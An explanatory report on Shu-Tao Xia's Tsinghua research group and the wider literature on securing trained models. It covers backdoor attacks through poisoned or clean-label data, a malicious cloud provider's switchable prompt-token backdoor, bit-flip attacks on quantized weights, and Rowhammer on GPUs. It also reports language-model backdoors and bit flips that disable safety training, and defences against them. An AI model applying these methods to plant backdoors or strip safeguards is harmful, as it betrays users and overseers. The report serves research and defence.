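# Shu-Tao Xia's research group on securing trained models

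## Who Shu-Tao Xia is and how his group divides the threats to a model

Shu-Tao Xia (夏树涛) is a professor at Tsinghua University's Shenzhen International Graduate School in southern China. His research group works on coding, compression and computer vision, and since at least 2020 it has also published regularly on the security of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples and correcting its errors. Nobody can tell everything a network will do from its weights, so a model can have behaviour its owner never asked for, and an owner who suspects that a rival's model is a copy has trouble proving it. The group's security papers deal with both problems. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from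 a fixed list, and the definitions below assume that task.

### Xia's career and the authorship of the papers

Xia came to AI security from coding theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data so that errors can be found and corrected. According to Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School's profile, *Shu-Tao Xia*, he studied mathematics at Nankai University, took a doctorate there in information theory and coding in January 1997, and spent a year as a visiting scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He has worked at the Shenzhen school since January 2004 and became a professor in 2007. The profile lists AI security as one of his four research areas, along with information theory and coding, machine learning, and computer vision. Of the twelve funded projects it lists, six are about codes, and only one, on protecting facial information on smart devices, has a title that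 suggests AI security.

Students such as Yiming Li and Jiawang Bai led most of the security papers. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher. Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School's publication list, *夏树涛* (2025), lists Li first on a survey of backdoors and on several papers about proving who owns a dataset or a model. Bai is first on papers about altering a model's weights, and Xia's name comes at or near the end. Li (2023) also suggests a leading role in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, writing "I wrote a survey" about a paper with four authors, including Xia.

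Xia also supervises students jointly with colleagues. Yang Bai, a co-author of several of the papers, names Yong Jiang and Xia as doctoral advisers, and Hao Fang, a master's student in trustworthy AI, names Bin Chen and Xia. Not all of the students' work belongs to the group. For example, Li's dissertation includes an attack that uses invisible patterns that differ from image to image, which appeared in 2021 without Xia as an author.

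Xia appears to have given no interviews or talks on AI security and written no essays on it, so the only evidence of shared views is what recurs in the group's papers. The demand that a mark of ownership be "harmless", for instance, appears in the titles of papers with two different first authors, Li and Junfeng Guo. But Li also co-authored Guo's paper, so the view may be Li's as much as Xia's. The papers are not consistent about priorities. In a dissertation, Li calls attacks through training data more threatening than attacks on the weights because they fit more situations, but in the same year Li and Xia co-authored a paper on attacking the weights. A dissertation has to justify its choice of topic, so it would be a mistake to take Li's ranking for the group's.

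### The stages of a model's life

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that building a model takes many steps, and each step gives an attacker an opportunity. Data and computing power are expensive, so developers often let strangers control part of the process by taking datasets from the internet, renting machines to train on, or downloading a model that somebody else has trained.

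Suppose a company wants a camera to recognise traffic signs. It first collects pictures, and whoever supplied them may have altered a few so that any model trained on them learns a hidden rule. It then trains its model, perhaps on a rented cloud platform, whose operator could swap the data or change how the training runs. The company might instead skip both steps and use a model that another party has released, either as files or through an API, an interface that takes a customer's picture and returns only the answer. That model may already contain a hidden rule.

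Once the camera is on the road, the weights are stored in its memory, and an attacker who can reach that memory needs no training data. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack at this deployment stage. It changes single stored bits in a quantized model, whose weights are short integers. The survey also describes a cruder method for this stage, in which the attacker attaches a small malicious network to the original one.

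The last threat is copying. Once the company has a model worth stealing, its customers may try to copy it. In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) rank thieves by their access to the model, from those who have its files down to those who can only send it queries and train a substitute on the answers.

Damage done at an early stage can survive later ones. Li and colleagues report that Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and that the backdoors still worked after a user had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for tasks such as spam detection. The stages therefore show where an attacker gets in, but the harm may only appear much later.

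### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker. The pattern is called the trigger, and the output the attacker wants it to produce is called the target label. In the survey's opening example, the model classifies handwritten digits, the trigger is a black square in the bottom right corner, and the target label is 0. The attacker adds the square to some of the training images and relabels them as 0. A model trained on these images along with the unaltered ones still classifies ordinary digits correctly, but it labels any digit with the square as 0.

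Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images to which it gives the target label. The attacker wants both to be high.

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the model classifies 9,300 of them correctly. Its benign accuracy is 93%. The tester then stamps the trigger on the images, leaving out the 1,000 that already belong to the target class, because the model should give them that label anyway. If the model classifies 8,910 of the remaining 9,000 as the target class, the attack success rate is 99%. A clean model with the same accuracy would get about 630 of those 9,000 images wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 70 images, less than 1%, to the target class.

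Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the gap between 1% and 99%. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary images sees 93% in both cases. Li and colleagues also measure stealth by the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, and by how much an altered image differs from the original. The smaller these are, the harder the attack is to notice.

### Three scenarios and who controls what

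Whether an attack is possible, and whether anyone can undo it, depends on what the attacker and the defender can each access. The survey groups scenarios by what the user takes from a third party, and tracks each side's access to four things: the training data, the training schedule (the settings and order of the training run), the model, and the inference pipeline (everything that happens to an input once the model is in use).

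| The user takes from a third party | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training data | Training data, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| A training platform | Training data, training schedule | Trained model, inference pipeline |
| A finished model | Training data, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model only if its files are available |

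With a third-party dataset, the attacker acts only once, and the user can still inspect the data, discard suspicious images, change the training process and examine the result. With a third-party platform, the user hands over clean data, a model design and a training schedule, and the platform may secretly replace the data or alter the schedule. Li and colleagues argue that it can't change the design because the user would notice. This assumes the user checks, though comparing the submitted design with the returned one takes little work. With a third-party model, the user hasn't seen any of how it was made.

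With each row down the table, the defender hands over one more part of the work, which gives the attacker more power and the defender less. Whoever trains the model decides what it learns, and a defender who didn't train it has only the result to go by. Attacks therefore carry over to the rows below, and defences to the rows above. A platform operator or a model's seller can do anything that a malicious data supplier can. A defence that only changes the input before it reaches the model works in all three situations, while one that needs the whole training set is useless to somebody who downloaded a finished model.

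In their survey, Li and colleagues use this to weigh the attacks in the literature. Nguyen and Tran had built the first backdoor in which every image carries a different trigger, and it got past many defences. Li and colleagues still consider it less of a practical threat, partly because altering images isn't enough. The attacker must also control the quantity that training minimises, which fewer people are in a position to do.

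A backdoored model is hardest to repair when users can reach it only through an API. A user who has the model's files can retrain it on a small set of clean images, which changes the weights and tends to weaken the backdoor. An API user can't change the weights, but can alter a picture before sending it to try to disrupt the trigger, or refuse to act on an answer that looks wrong. Some researchers have reconstructed triggers from a model's answers alone, which may reveal a backdoor but doesn't remove it. Only the provider, who is the attacker in this scenario, can do that.

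An honest provider has good reason to keep the model's files private, since stealing a model is harder through queries than by copying its files. But this secrecy also stops honest customers from checking or repairing the model they are paying for. The three scenarios don't cover this conflict, because in them the supplier is always the attacker and the user is always the defender. They also leave out attacks in which an intruder alters a sound model after delivery. The survey covers these attacks in a separate chapter, and they don't fit the table.

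### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with two other attacks on neural networks. The clearest way to tell the three apart is by who controls the training and who controls the input.

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, calculated disturbance that makes the model answer wrongly. The attacker plays no part in training, and the model may not have been tampered with. To find a disturbance that works, the attacker queries the model repeatedly or follows its gradients (how the output shifts as each pixel changes). A backdoor attacker does the work before the model is in use, and can then add the known trigger to an image without any queries or calculation.

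Li and colleagues infer that adversarial attacks are often too slow to carry out in real time, whereas a backdoor attack works immediately. The argument is weaker for universal perturbations, which are single disturbances that work on most images. An attacker can compute one in advance and reuse it much like a trigger, and they concede that the two attacks seem to be the same in this respect.

Their better argument is that the two threats have different causes, so it would be wrong to expect one defense to stop both. Adversarial examples exist because models and people respond to different things in a picture. Backdoors exist because a network will learn almost any regularity in its training data, including a link that someone deliberately planted between a black square and the digit 0. The survey cites experiments by Weng and colleagues in which adversarial training, which hardens a model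 by training it on adversarial examples, could make the model more vulnerable to backdoors.

The backdoor attacker doesn't need to control the inference pipeline, but someone usually has to present the trigger to the model. In face recognition, the trigger can be a pair of glasses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, instead used features that some cars already have, such as green paint or racing stripes, so an unaltered photograph of such a car activates the backdoor.

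Data poisoning and many backdoors both rely on altering training data, but they differ in the attacker's control over the input afterwards. In what the survey calls advanced data poisoning, the attacker picks a few images in advance and gets the model to misclassify only those. There is no trigger, and the attacker can't extend the effect to a new image later. With a backdoor, the attacker can target any image by adding the trigger to it.

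Classical data poisoning, unlike a backdoor, makes the model less accurate in general by exploiting how sensitive training is to small shifts in the data. Users can detect the drop in accuracy by testing the trained model on their own clean data. They can learn very little about a backdoor from this test, because the model in the invented example would pass it with 93% accuracy.

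## Poisoned training data and models from third parties

Someone who supplies a poisoned dataset never touches the victim's computer. The victim's own training run plants the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain how in their survey, with a formula that covers most attacks through training data. The attacker poisons some of the training images with the aim of making this sum as small as possible:

standard risk + λ1 × backdoor risk + λ2 × perceivable risk

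Standard risk is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies. Backdoor risk is the share of triggered images to which it fails to give the label the attacker wants. Perceivable risk is the share of poisoned samples that a person or a program can recognise as malicious. The multipliers λ1 and λ2 express how much the attacker values making the backdoor work and keeping it hidden, relative to the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

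The simplest case is BadNets, the attack by Gu and colleagues that opened the field. Its trigger is fixed in advance, and λ2 is 0 because the attacker makes no effort to hide it. Li and colleagues set λ1 to the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 2,500 are poisoned, so that λ1 is 2,500/47,500. The standard risk is the number of errors on clean images divided by 47,500. The backdoor risk is the number of errors on poisoned images divided by 2,500, and multiplying it by λ1 changes that divisor to 47,500. The sum of the two is therefore the total number of errors on the whole dataset divided by 47,500. Ordinary training is designed to reduce this total, or a smooth stand-in for it because a raw count of errors gives training no gradient to follow, so a victim who trains in the usual way is also optimising the attacker's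 objective.

Setting λ2 to infinity rules out every poisoned sample that a detector would catch, leaving only invisible triggers. An attacker can also search for the best trigger instead of using a fixed one, though Li and colleagues warn that such triggers often work poorly on models other than the one used in the search.

### Why correct labels weaken the poison

Even when a trigger is invisible, someone inspecting the data may notice a wrong label, such as a cat labelled "dog". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. According to the survey, these attacks are stealthier but usually less effective.

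*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Xia co-authored, attributes the weakness of clean-label attacks to competition between features. A model can learn the label "dog" from the dog in a correctly labelled image, but if the image shows a cat, only the trigger explains the label, so the model learns the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) gives much the same explanation and concludes that clean-label attacks succeed more often if the attacker poisons images that are hard to recognise as members of their class.

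To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues took two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image and restricted them to the target class. They used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered 80% of the target class. The attacks succeeded only 0.9% to 2.2% of the time. But part of the failure comes from the kind of trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, fixed versions of the same triggers beat the varying ones by more than 30 percentage points. The team instead used a natural attribute, such as a hairstyle, as the trigger, which can change a large part of the picture without looking out of place.

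Kirci and Gursoy (2025) describe the same trade-off for text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, so it isn't limited to images.

### The lock, the key and the fit between them

Li and colleagues compare a backdoor to a lock and its trigger to a key. An attack needs a backdoor in the model, a trigger in the input, and a match between the two, so a defender only has to prevent one of these.

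Fine-pruning removes a backdoor from the model. Its inventors noticed that the neurons serving a backdoor are mostly inactive on ordinary images, so they delete the inactive neurons and then briefly retrain the model on clean data. A defender can also stop the trigger from reaching the model by filtering inputs. Yansong Gao's team lays different pictures over a suspicious image and compares the model's predictions. The predictions for an ordinary image change with the overlay, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label, so the system rejects inputs whose predictions hardly vary. Another defense is to shrink or flip each image before the model receives it, so that the trigger has the wrong size or position to activate the backdoor. In an earlier paper, Li, Xia and others found that such small changes can sharply reduce an attack's success, but they also showed how attackers can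 prepare a backdoor that survives them.

These defences are all empirical because each relies on a regularity observed in existing attacks, and an attacker may find a way to avoid it. Certified defences come with a proof. Those in the survey use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise and combines the resulting predictions. Under certain assumptions, this guarantees that no alteration within a given radius can change the answer. Li and colleagues judge that certified defences generally do worse in practice because real conditions rarely meet their assumptions.

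### Training on a dataset that may be poisoned

Xia's group has worked mostly on empirical defences. The clearest example is ASD, introduced in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023). It is designed for someone who has a suspicious dataset but controls the training. ASD keeps all the images but divides them into a clean pool, whose labels the model can use, and a polluted pool, whose labels it ignores. The model learns from both pools by semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. It can still learn what cats look like from a triggered cat image in the polluted pool, but that image can't teach it to link the trigger to the target label.

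The difficulty is separating clean images from poisoned ones. ASD starts with ten trusted images per class and gradually adds those with the lowest loss, meaning those whose labels best match the model's predictions. Later it admits the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss. By then it has admitted most of the easy clean images, but clean images that are hard to classify are difficult to tell from poisoned ones because both have a high loss.

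To tell hard clean images from poisoned ones, ASD makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it for one pass on the entire dataset, labels included. The copy learns the poisoned samples quickly, because a trigger is an easy pattern, but barely improves on the hard clean images. ASD moves the images on which the copy improves least into the clean pool and discards the copy. In one set of tests, benign accuracy reached only about 80% without this step.

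Gao and colleagues tried six attacks on each of three datasets. The averages for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, were as follows:

| Defence | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 99.4% | not given |
| Fine-pruning | 91.5% | 75.8% | not given |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 88.7% | 2.1% | 3,200 seconds |
| Decoupling-based defence | 91.5% | 17.0% | 45,850 seconds |
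| ASD | 93.3% | 1.1% | 9,990 seconds |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of BadNets to 1.8% but left WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of stamping a patch on it, at 98.6%. The decoupling-based defence, which learns image features without labels before it uses any, kept five attacks below 1% but failed completely against the sixth. One of the six, a clean-label attack, succeeded against undefended models 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 42.8% on a subset of ImageNet.

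ASD can fail if some of its 100 trusted seed images are poisoned. The defence still worked with up to three poisoned images, but with four, the success rate of two of the four attacks tested rose to about 99%. A user with no trustworthy images from the dataset can start with 100 images from another dataset, which kept every attack's success rate below 4% in the team's tests.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), other researchers compared ASD with a newer defence on a dataset with 100 classes. ASD held BadNets' success rate to 1.96%, but benign accuracy fell from 73.14% to 70.18%. The newer defence did better on both measures, stopping the attack entirely with 75.53% benign accuracy.

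### A cloud provider that can switch the backdoor off

None of this helps a customer who outsources the training. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which Xia also co-authored, considers a customer who asks a cloud provider to adapt a large pre-trained image model to a new task. The customer supplies the training pictures and gets back an API. The provider leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small extra inputs, called prompt tokens, which steer the model towards the task.

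In the attack, a malicious provider holds back one extra token. The model classifies even triggered images correctly while the token is detached, but the trigger produces the target label once the provider attaches it. The user has nothing to inspect, and the provider can remove the token at any time, so the survey's assumption that users would notice a changed design fails here.

Across 17 image tasks, the attack succeeded 97.90% of the time on average with the token attached. Benign accuracy averaged 59.95%, compared with 61.48% for unattacked models. With the token detached, accuracy on triggered images was 60.82%, so even a customer who guessed the trigger and tested it would find almost nothing wrong.

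Yang and colleagues also tested detectors against the attack, including Scale-Up, which Yiming Li and Junfeng Guo had helped to develop. Scale-Up's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.49, about the same as chance. But the team ran the detectors with the token detached, which switches the backdoor off, and measured the attack with the token attached. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform for a customer who keeps it running on live inputs. The repair results are more worrying, because two methods that retrain the model with 1,000 clean images left the attack success rate above 96%.

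### The survey's open questions after 2025

The 2022 version of the survey ends with five subjects that Li and colleagues considered under-studied: trigger design, semantic and physical attacks, tasks other than image classification, effective and efficient defences, and how backdoors work. Much has changed since then, largely because researchers turned to language models, which generate text and are usually trained to refuse harmful requests.

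Li and colleagues wanted work on trigger design to pay more attention to how little poisoned data an attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this for a simple backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

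For the largest models, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. This is a problem for the survey's framework, which measures stealth partly by the poisoning rate. If success depends on the number of documents, a larger dataset lowers the rate, which looks reassuring, but doesn't make the attack any harder. Gibberish is easy to plant, but success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

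Semantic triggers use the meaning of an input instead of an added mark, and recent papers extend them beyond the survey's example of green cars. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) applies them to models that handle pictures and text together, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses emotional style to activate a backdoor in a language model. Such triggers are hard to filter out because there is no added mark to find. In 2024, Ni and colleagues also described a physical attack against driving systems built on vision-language models.

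The survey's call for work on other tasks has had the largest response. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark for attacks on vision-language models, and *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) concerns the retrievers that fetch documents for AI search agents. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (2025), Kong, Fang and colleagues, including Xia, showed that fine-tuning data containing only harmless-looking examples can plant a backdoor that defeats a language model's safety training.

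The survey's formula is harder to apply to these cases. Its backdoor risk counts the triggered inputs that the model doesn't assign to a specified target label, and a model that answers arbitrary requests has no such label. Souly and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer complied with the request or refused it. The formula still works if a judge's verdict replaces the label, but the measurement then depends on the judge's accuracy.

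Open-ended answers also defeat an older family of defences that reconstruct the trigger by searching for one pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, point out that when a backdoor switches off a model's refusals, the harmful output differs with every request, so there is no single output to search for. Because refusals are alike, their defence checks for those instead. It joins each incoming prompt to a harmful question that the model reliably refuses. If the refusals largely disappear, the prompt probably contains a trigger.

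This defence works through an API, as the survey had called for, and its average AUROC was above 99.6%. Yiming Li is a corresponding author, but Xia isn't involved. In the survey's terms, the defence keeps the trigger from reaching the backdoor. It needs several extra answers from the model for each check, and it might miss a backdoor that slants answers on some topic without affecting refusals.

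*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor when the model's files are available. The team trains pairs of models, one clean and one backdoored, and subtracts the weights of one from the other. The differences produced by various attacks point in similar directions, so the team combines them into a few prototypes, finds the one closest to a suspicious model's changes, and weakens the matching components in its upper layers. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, with a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance. Building the collection of model pairs takes work, but the defender can reuse it, and repairing each new model needs no further training. This makes progress on the survey's complaint about the resources defences require, although an attacker who can try repeatedly could still exploit a success rate of several per cent.

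The similarity between weight changes is also evidence about the mechanism of backdoors, which Li and colleagues called the field's "holy grail". *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022), an earlier paper from Xia's group, approached the question through the structure of models. Models learn triggers quickly, as ASD's temporary copy shows, but they learn them less well when an image's real content already explains its label. Different attacks also leave related traces in the weights. Together, these observations are enough to build defences on, but they fall well short of explaining what happens inside a model when a trigger appears.

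### Whether defences still fall to adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues claim in their survey that later attacks, designed with a particular defence in mind, bypassed almost all the empirical defences. They cite two papers, which is weak support for "almost all".

Results from the newer defences appear to contradict the claim. Gao and colleagues built an attack against ASD, choosing a trigger that should make poisoned and clean samples improve at similar rates. It succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with ASD. The adaptive attack in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* succeeded only 0.01% of the time, and Chen and colleagues report that their method withstands attackers who know about it.

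In each case, however, the inventors of the defence also designed the attack, whereas the survey's claim was about later attacks by people trying to break the defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that their attack failed because the attacker had optimised the trigger on a separate clean model and it transferred poorly to the model being trained. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* offers a similar explanation. If that is right, these particular attacks were weak, and a trigger that transfers better might succeed.

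The claim fairly described the defences available in 2022, and tests of this kind can't overturn it. These tests also don't show that the newer defences will fail. Until outsiders have seriously tried to break a defence, a low attack success rate is best read as showing that it works against the attacks its inventors thought of.

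## Altering the weights of a deployed model

An attacker can alter a deployed model's weights in memory, so a user who has checked the training data and scanned the finished model for backdoors can still end up running a model that the attacker controls. In three papers from 2021 to 2023, Xia and several co-authors worked out how few bits the attacker has to change.

### How a single bit changes a weight

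Developers often quantize a model before putting it on a device, because short integers take up less memory than long decimals. In an 8-bit model, each weight is stored as an integer from −128 to 127, which the model multiplies by the layer's step size to get the weight's real value. The integers are in two's complement, a notation in which the eight bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

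The number 5 is therefore 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the last bit gives 00000100, or 4, which hardly changes the weight. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a step size of 0.01, the weight jumps from 0.05 to −1.23.

### Choosing which bits to flip

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to make a deployed classifier misclassify one particular image as a class the attacker chooses. The attack leaves the image unchanged and aims to change the model's other predictions as little as possible. The paper assumes a very strong attacker, who knows the model's architecture, all its weights and where each is stored in memory, and can flip any of their bits. The attacker also has a small set of ordinary images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet) but plays no part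 in training.

The attack changes only the model's last layer, which gives each class a score. The model answers with the class that scores highest. If the picture belongs to class s and the attacker wants the answer t, it is enough to lower the score of s and raise the score of t, so the attack changes only the weights of those two classes. Let b be the original bits of these weights and b̂ the altered bits. The problem is then:

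minimise L1(b̂) + λ × L2(b̂), where every entry of b̂ is 0 or 1, and b̂ differs from b in at most k places

L1 measures how far the model is from classifying the chosen image as t, and it falls to zero once t outscores every other class by a set margin. L2 measures the model's errors on the ordinary images, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives those errors. The limit k on bit flips matters because flipping bits takes time and can make the machine behave in ways a monitor would notice.

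Choosing which bits to change is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The tiny adjustments used in training don't work here because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Trying every combination is also infeasible. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the weights of two classes take up 8,192 bits, and there are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of them.

Earlier attacks relied on rules of thumb, such as ranking bits by their gradients. Bai and colleagues instead let each bit take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, so the possible solutions fill a many-dimensional cube. They also require the solution to lie on a sphere that meets the cube only at its corners, where every value is exactly 0 or 1. Together, these conditions are equivalent to the original requirement that each bit be 0 or 1, and they allow the search to follow gradients. The team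 can't prove that the search always converges, but it did in their experiments.

The group attacked 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the attack succeeded every time with an average of 7.37 bit flips, and accuracy on other images fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%. The best earlier method needed 18.54 flips for the same success rate. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 92.16% to 88.20%. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the two classes whose weights change make up a fifth of the possible answers.

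Attacking VGG, an older and much wider network, took about 70 flips on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to VGG's width. They also tried a training defence called piece-wise clustering, which discourages weights close to zero. It raised the number of flips needed for ResNet to about 51, but the attack still succeeded every time. The defence also lowered the model's accuracy before any attack from 69.50% to 63.62%.

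### Flipping bits and designing a trigger together

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) generalized the formula so that the attacker can replace L1 with a different goal. One version searches for the bits to flip and a trigger at the same time, which plants a backdoor in a model that somebody else trained honestly. On the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, it succeeded 95.63% of the time with an average of 3.4 flips.

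A low flip count can be misleading here, because the trigger may cause most of the attack's effect. The team varied the trigger's size on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. A 6 × 6 pixel patch needed 14.9 flips and cut the model's accuracy to 51.84%. A 10 × 10 patch needed 4.3 flips. A 16 × 16 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture, needed an average of 0.1 flips over ten target classes, so almost all of these attacks left the weights unchanged. The patch alone was fooling the model, which makes it a universal perturbation and not a backdoor.

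### A released model that is one bit from an attack

Dong and colleagues also gave the attacker control of the training. The attacker might be an employee who trains the company's model, or an outsider who publishes a model for others to download, as in the third-party model scenario. This helps explain how the attacker could know every weight, which the earlier papers simply assumed.

The attacker searches for two models at once. The first classifies the chosen picture correctly, and the second gives it the attacker's label. Both must classify ordinary images accurately, and the search penalises every bit in which they differ. The attacker releases the first model, waits for a victim to deploy it, and then flips the bits that turn it into the second. Across the eight combinations of dataset, network and bit width the team tested, the attack took between 1.02 and 1.18 flips on average and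 succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

Flipping bits can make the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit ResNet's accuracy fell from 95.37% to 92.06%, while on ImageNet the loss was below one percentage point. Attacking several pictures at once was harder. With four, the average rose to 6.17 flips and accuracy dropped to 75.59%.

Dong and colleagues also ran the 2021 method on their own networks, and some of the results look very different from those in the original paper. These are the average numbers of flips for 8-bit models:

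| Dataset and type of network | 2021 method, in the 2021 paper | 2021 method, in the 2023 paper | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5.57 | 73.16 | 1.17 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 7.37 | 6.85 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 69.89 | 90.87 | 1.15 |

The two teams attacked different networks. On ImageNet, for instance, the 2021 paper used ResNet-18 and the 2023 paper used ResNet-34. The CIFAR-10 networks belong to the same family, but the 2023 paper's network was more accurate before the attack, at 95.37% against 92.16%. The jump from 5.57 to 73.16 therefore doesn't mean that either team made a mistake, and the two methods can be compared fairly only within the 2023 paper.

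### What inspecting the released model can miss

Dong and colleagues ran the backdoor detector DF-TND on 100 released models in each of the eight settings, and it flagged none of them. This is limited evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because DF-TND looks for malicious behaviour that a model already has, and the released model has none. Dong and colleagues say they knew of no detector designed for attacks on a single picture. The chosen picture lies unusually close to the boundary between two classes, but an inspector doesn't know which picture to test.

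Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained each released CIFAR-10 model further on 128 clean images and then flipped the bits they had planned to flip. The attack succeeded in only 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the network and bit width. The attacker can adapt by searching for new bits to flip. For the 8-bit ResNet, the new attack needed 3 to 10 flips on average, compared with 38 to 73 for a model nobody had tampered with. But the new search requires the fine-tuned weights, which an employee may be able to get but an outsider who published the original model usually can't. Fine-tuning in private therefore protects against the outsider better than one would expect from the team's figures.

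### Whether attackers can flip the bits they need

The main objection to all this work is that attackers can't freely choose which bits to flip in real memory. The group's own papers disagree on this. In the 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues write that existing techniques can precisely flip any bit in memory. Two years later, Dong and colleagues, again including Xia and Yiming Li, write that attackers can't flip as many bits as they like wherever they like. According to them, a state-of-the-art tool could flip one bit in each 4 KB of memory, or about one in every 4,000 neighbouring 8-bit weights. Flipping several bits close together was possible but very slow and less likely to succeed.

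That limit is a serious problem for the 2021 attack. In ResNet-18, each class has 512 one-byte weights in the last layer. If the memory holds each class's weights together, as is usual, the seven flips have to fit into two 512-byte stretches, and the tool could manage only about one flip in each. The 70 flips for VGG are even less plausible. Dong and colleagues used this limit to justify looking for a one-bit attack. Their method avoids the need for several flips close together, but it still has to flip one particular bit.

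Newer evidence shows that the fault affects hardware used for AI. Most of it concerns Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in data it has no permission to change. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on an NVIDIA graphics processor and reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. The attacker in their scenario is another user of the same processor. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025), which stores extra bits that allow the hardware to repair a single flip and detect some double ones.

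A year later the same researchers and Aditya Rajeev got past that protection. In *GPUThor* (2026), they found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, and hundreds of multi-bit flips that error correction couldn't repair. They could still take over the host computer with error correction on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

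Root (2026), in *GPUThor: another server attack attempt through the GPU*, written for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and this type of attack "largely theoretical". Vulnerability also depends on the type of memory. Tom's Hardware describes tests by another team, who found most of 25 graphics processors with GDDR6 memory vulnerable but couldn't compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

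The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, but it still applies to the attacks in the group's papers. Ruining a model's accuracy is much easier than changing its answer to one picture, because many different bit flips can do it. Even on the most vulnerable card in *GPUThor*, fewer than one bit in 20,000 flipped, so a particular bit will rarely be among them unless the attacker can influence where the model is stored in memory. An attacker who has taken over the whole computer can overwrite the weights, so they have no reason to limit the number of flips.

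### Language models and the questions left open

Bai and colleagues ended their 2022 paper by suggesting that researchers could give the attack other goals, extend it to tasks such as face recognition and autonomous driving, study attackers who know less about the model, and use the attack to measure how robust different models are.

Much of the later work on new goals and tasks has used language models, which the paper didn't mention. *SBFA* (2025) introduced an attack that cripples a language model with a single bit flip, whether the weights are integers or floating-point numbers. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of LLaMA3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. According to *TFL* (2026), another attack, PrisonBreak, disabled models' safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 flips, and the models then produced harmful content. The attack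 in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) is instead meant to make a model generate text endlessly. A model with billions of weights can evidently depend on very few of them, so size alone offers little protection.

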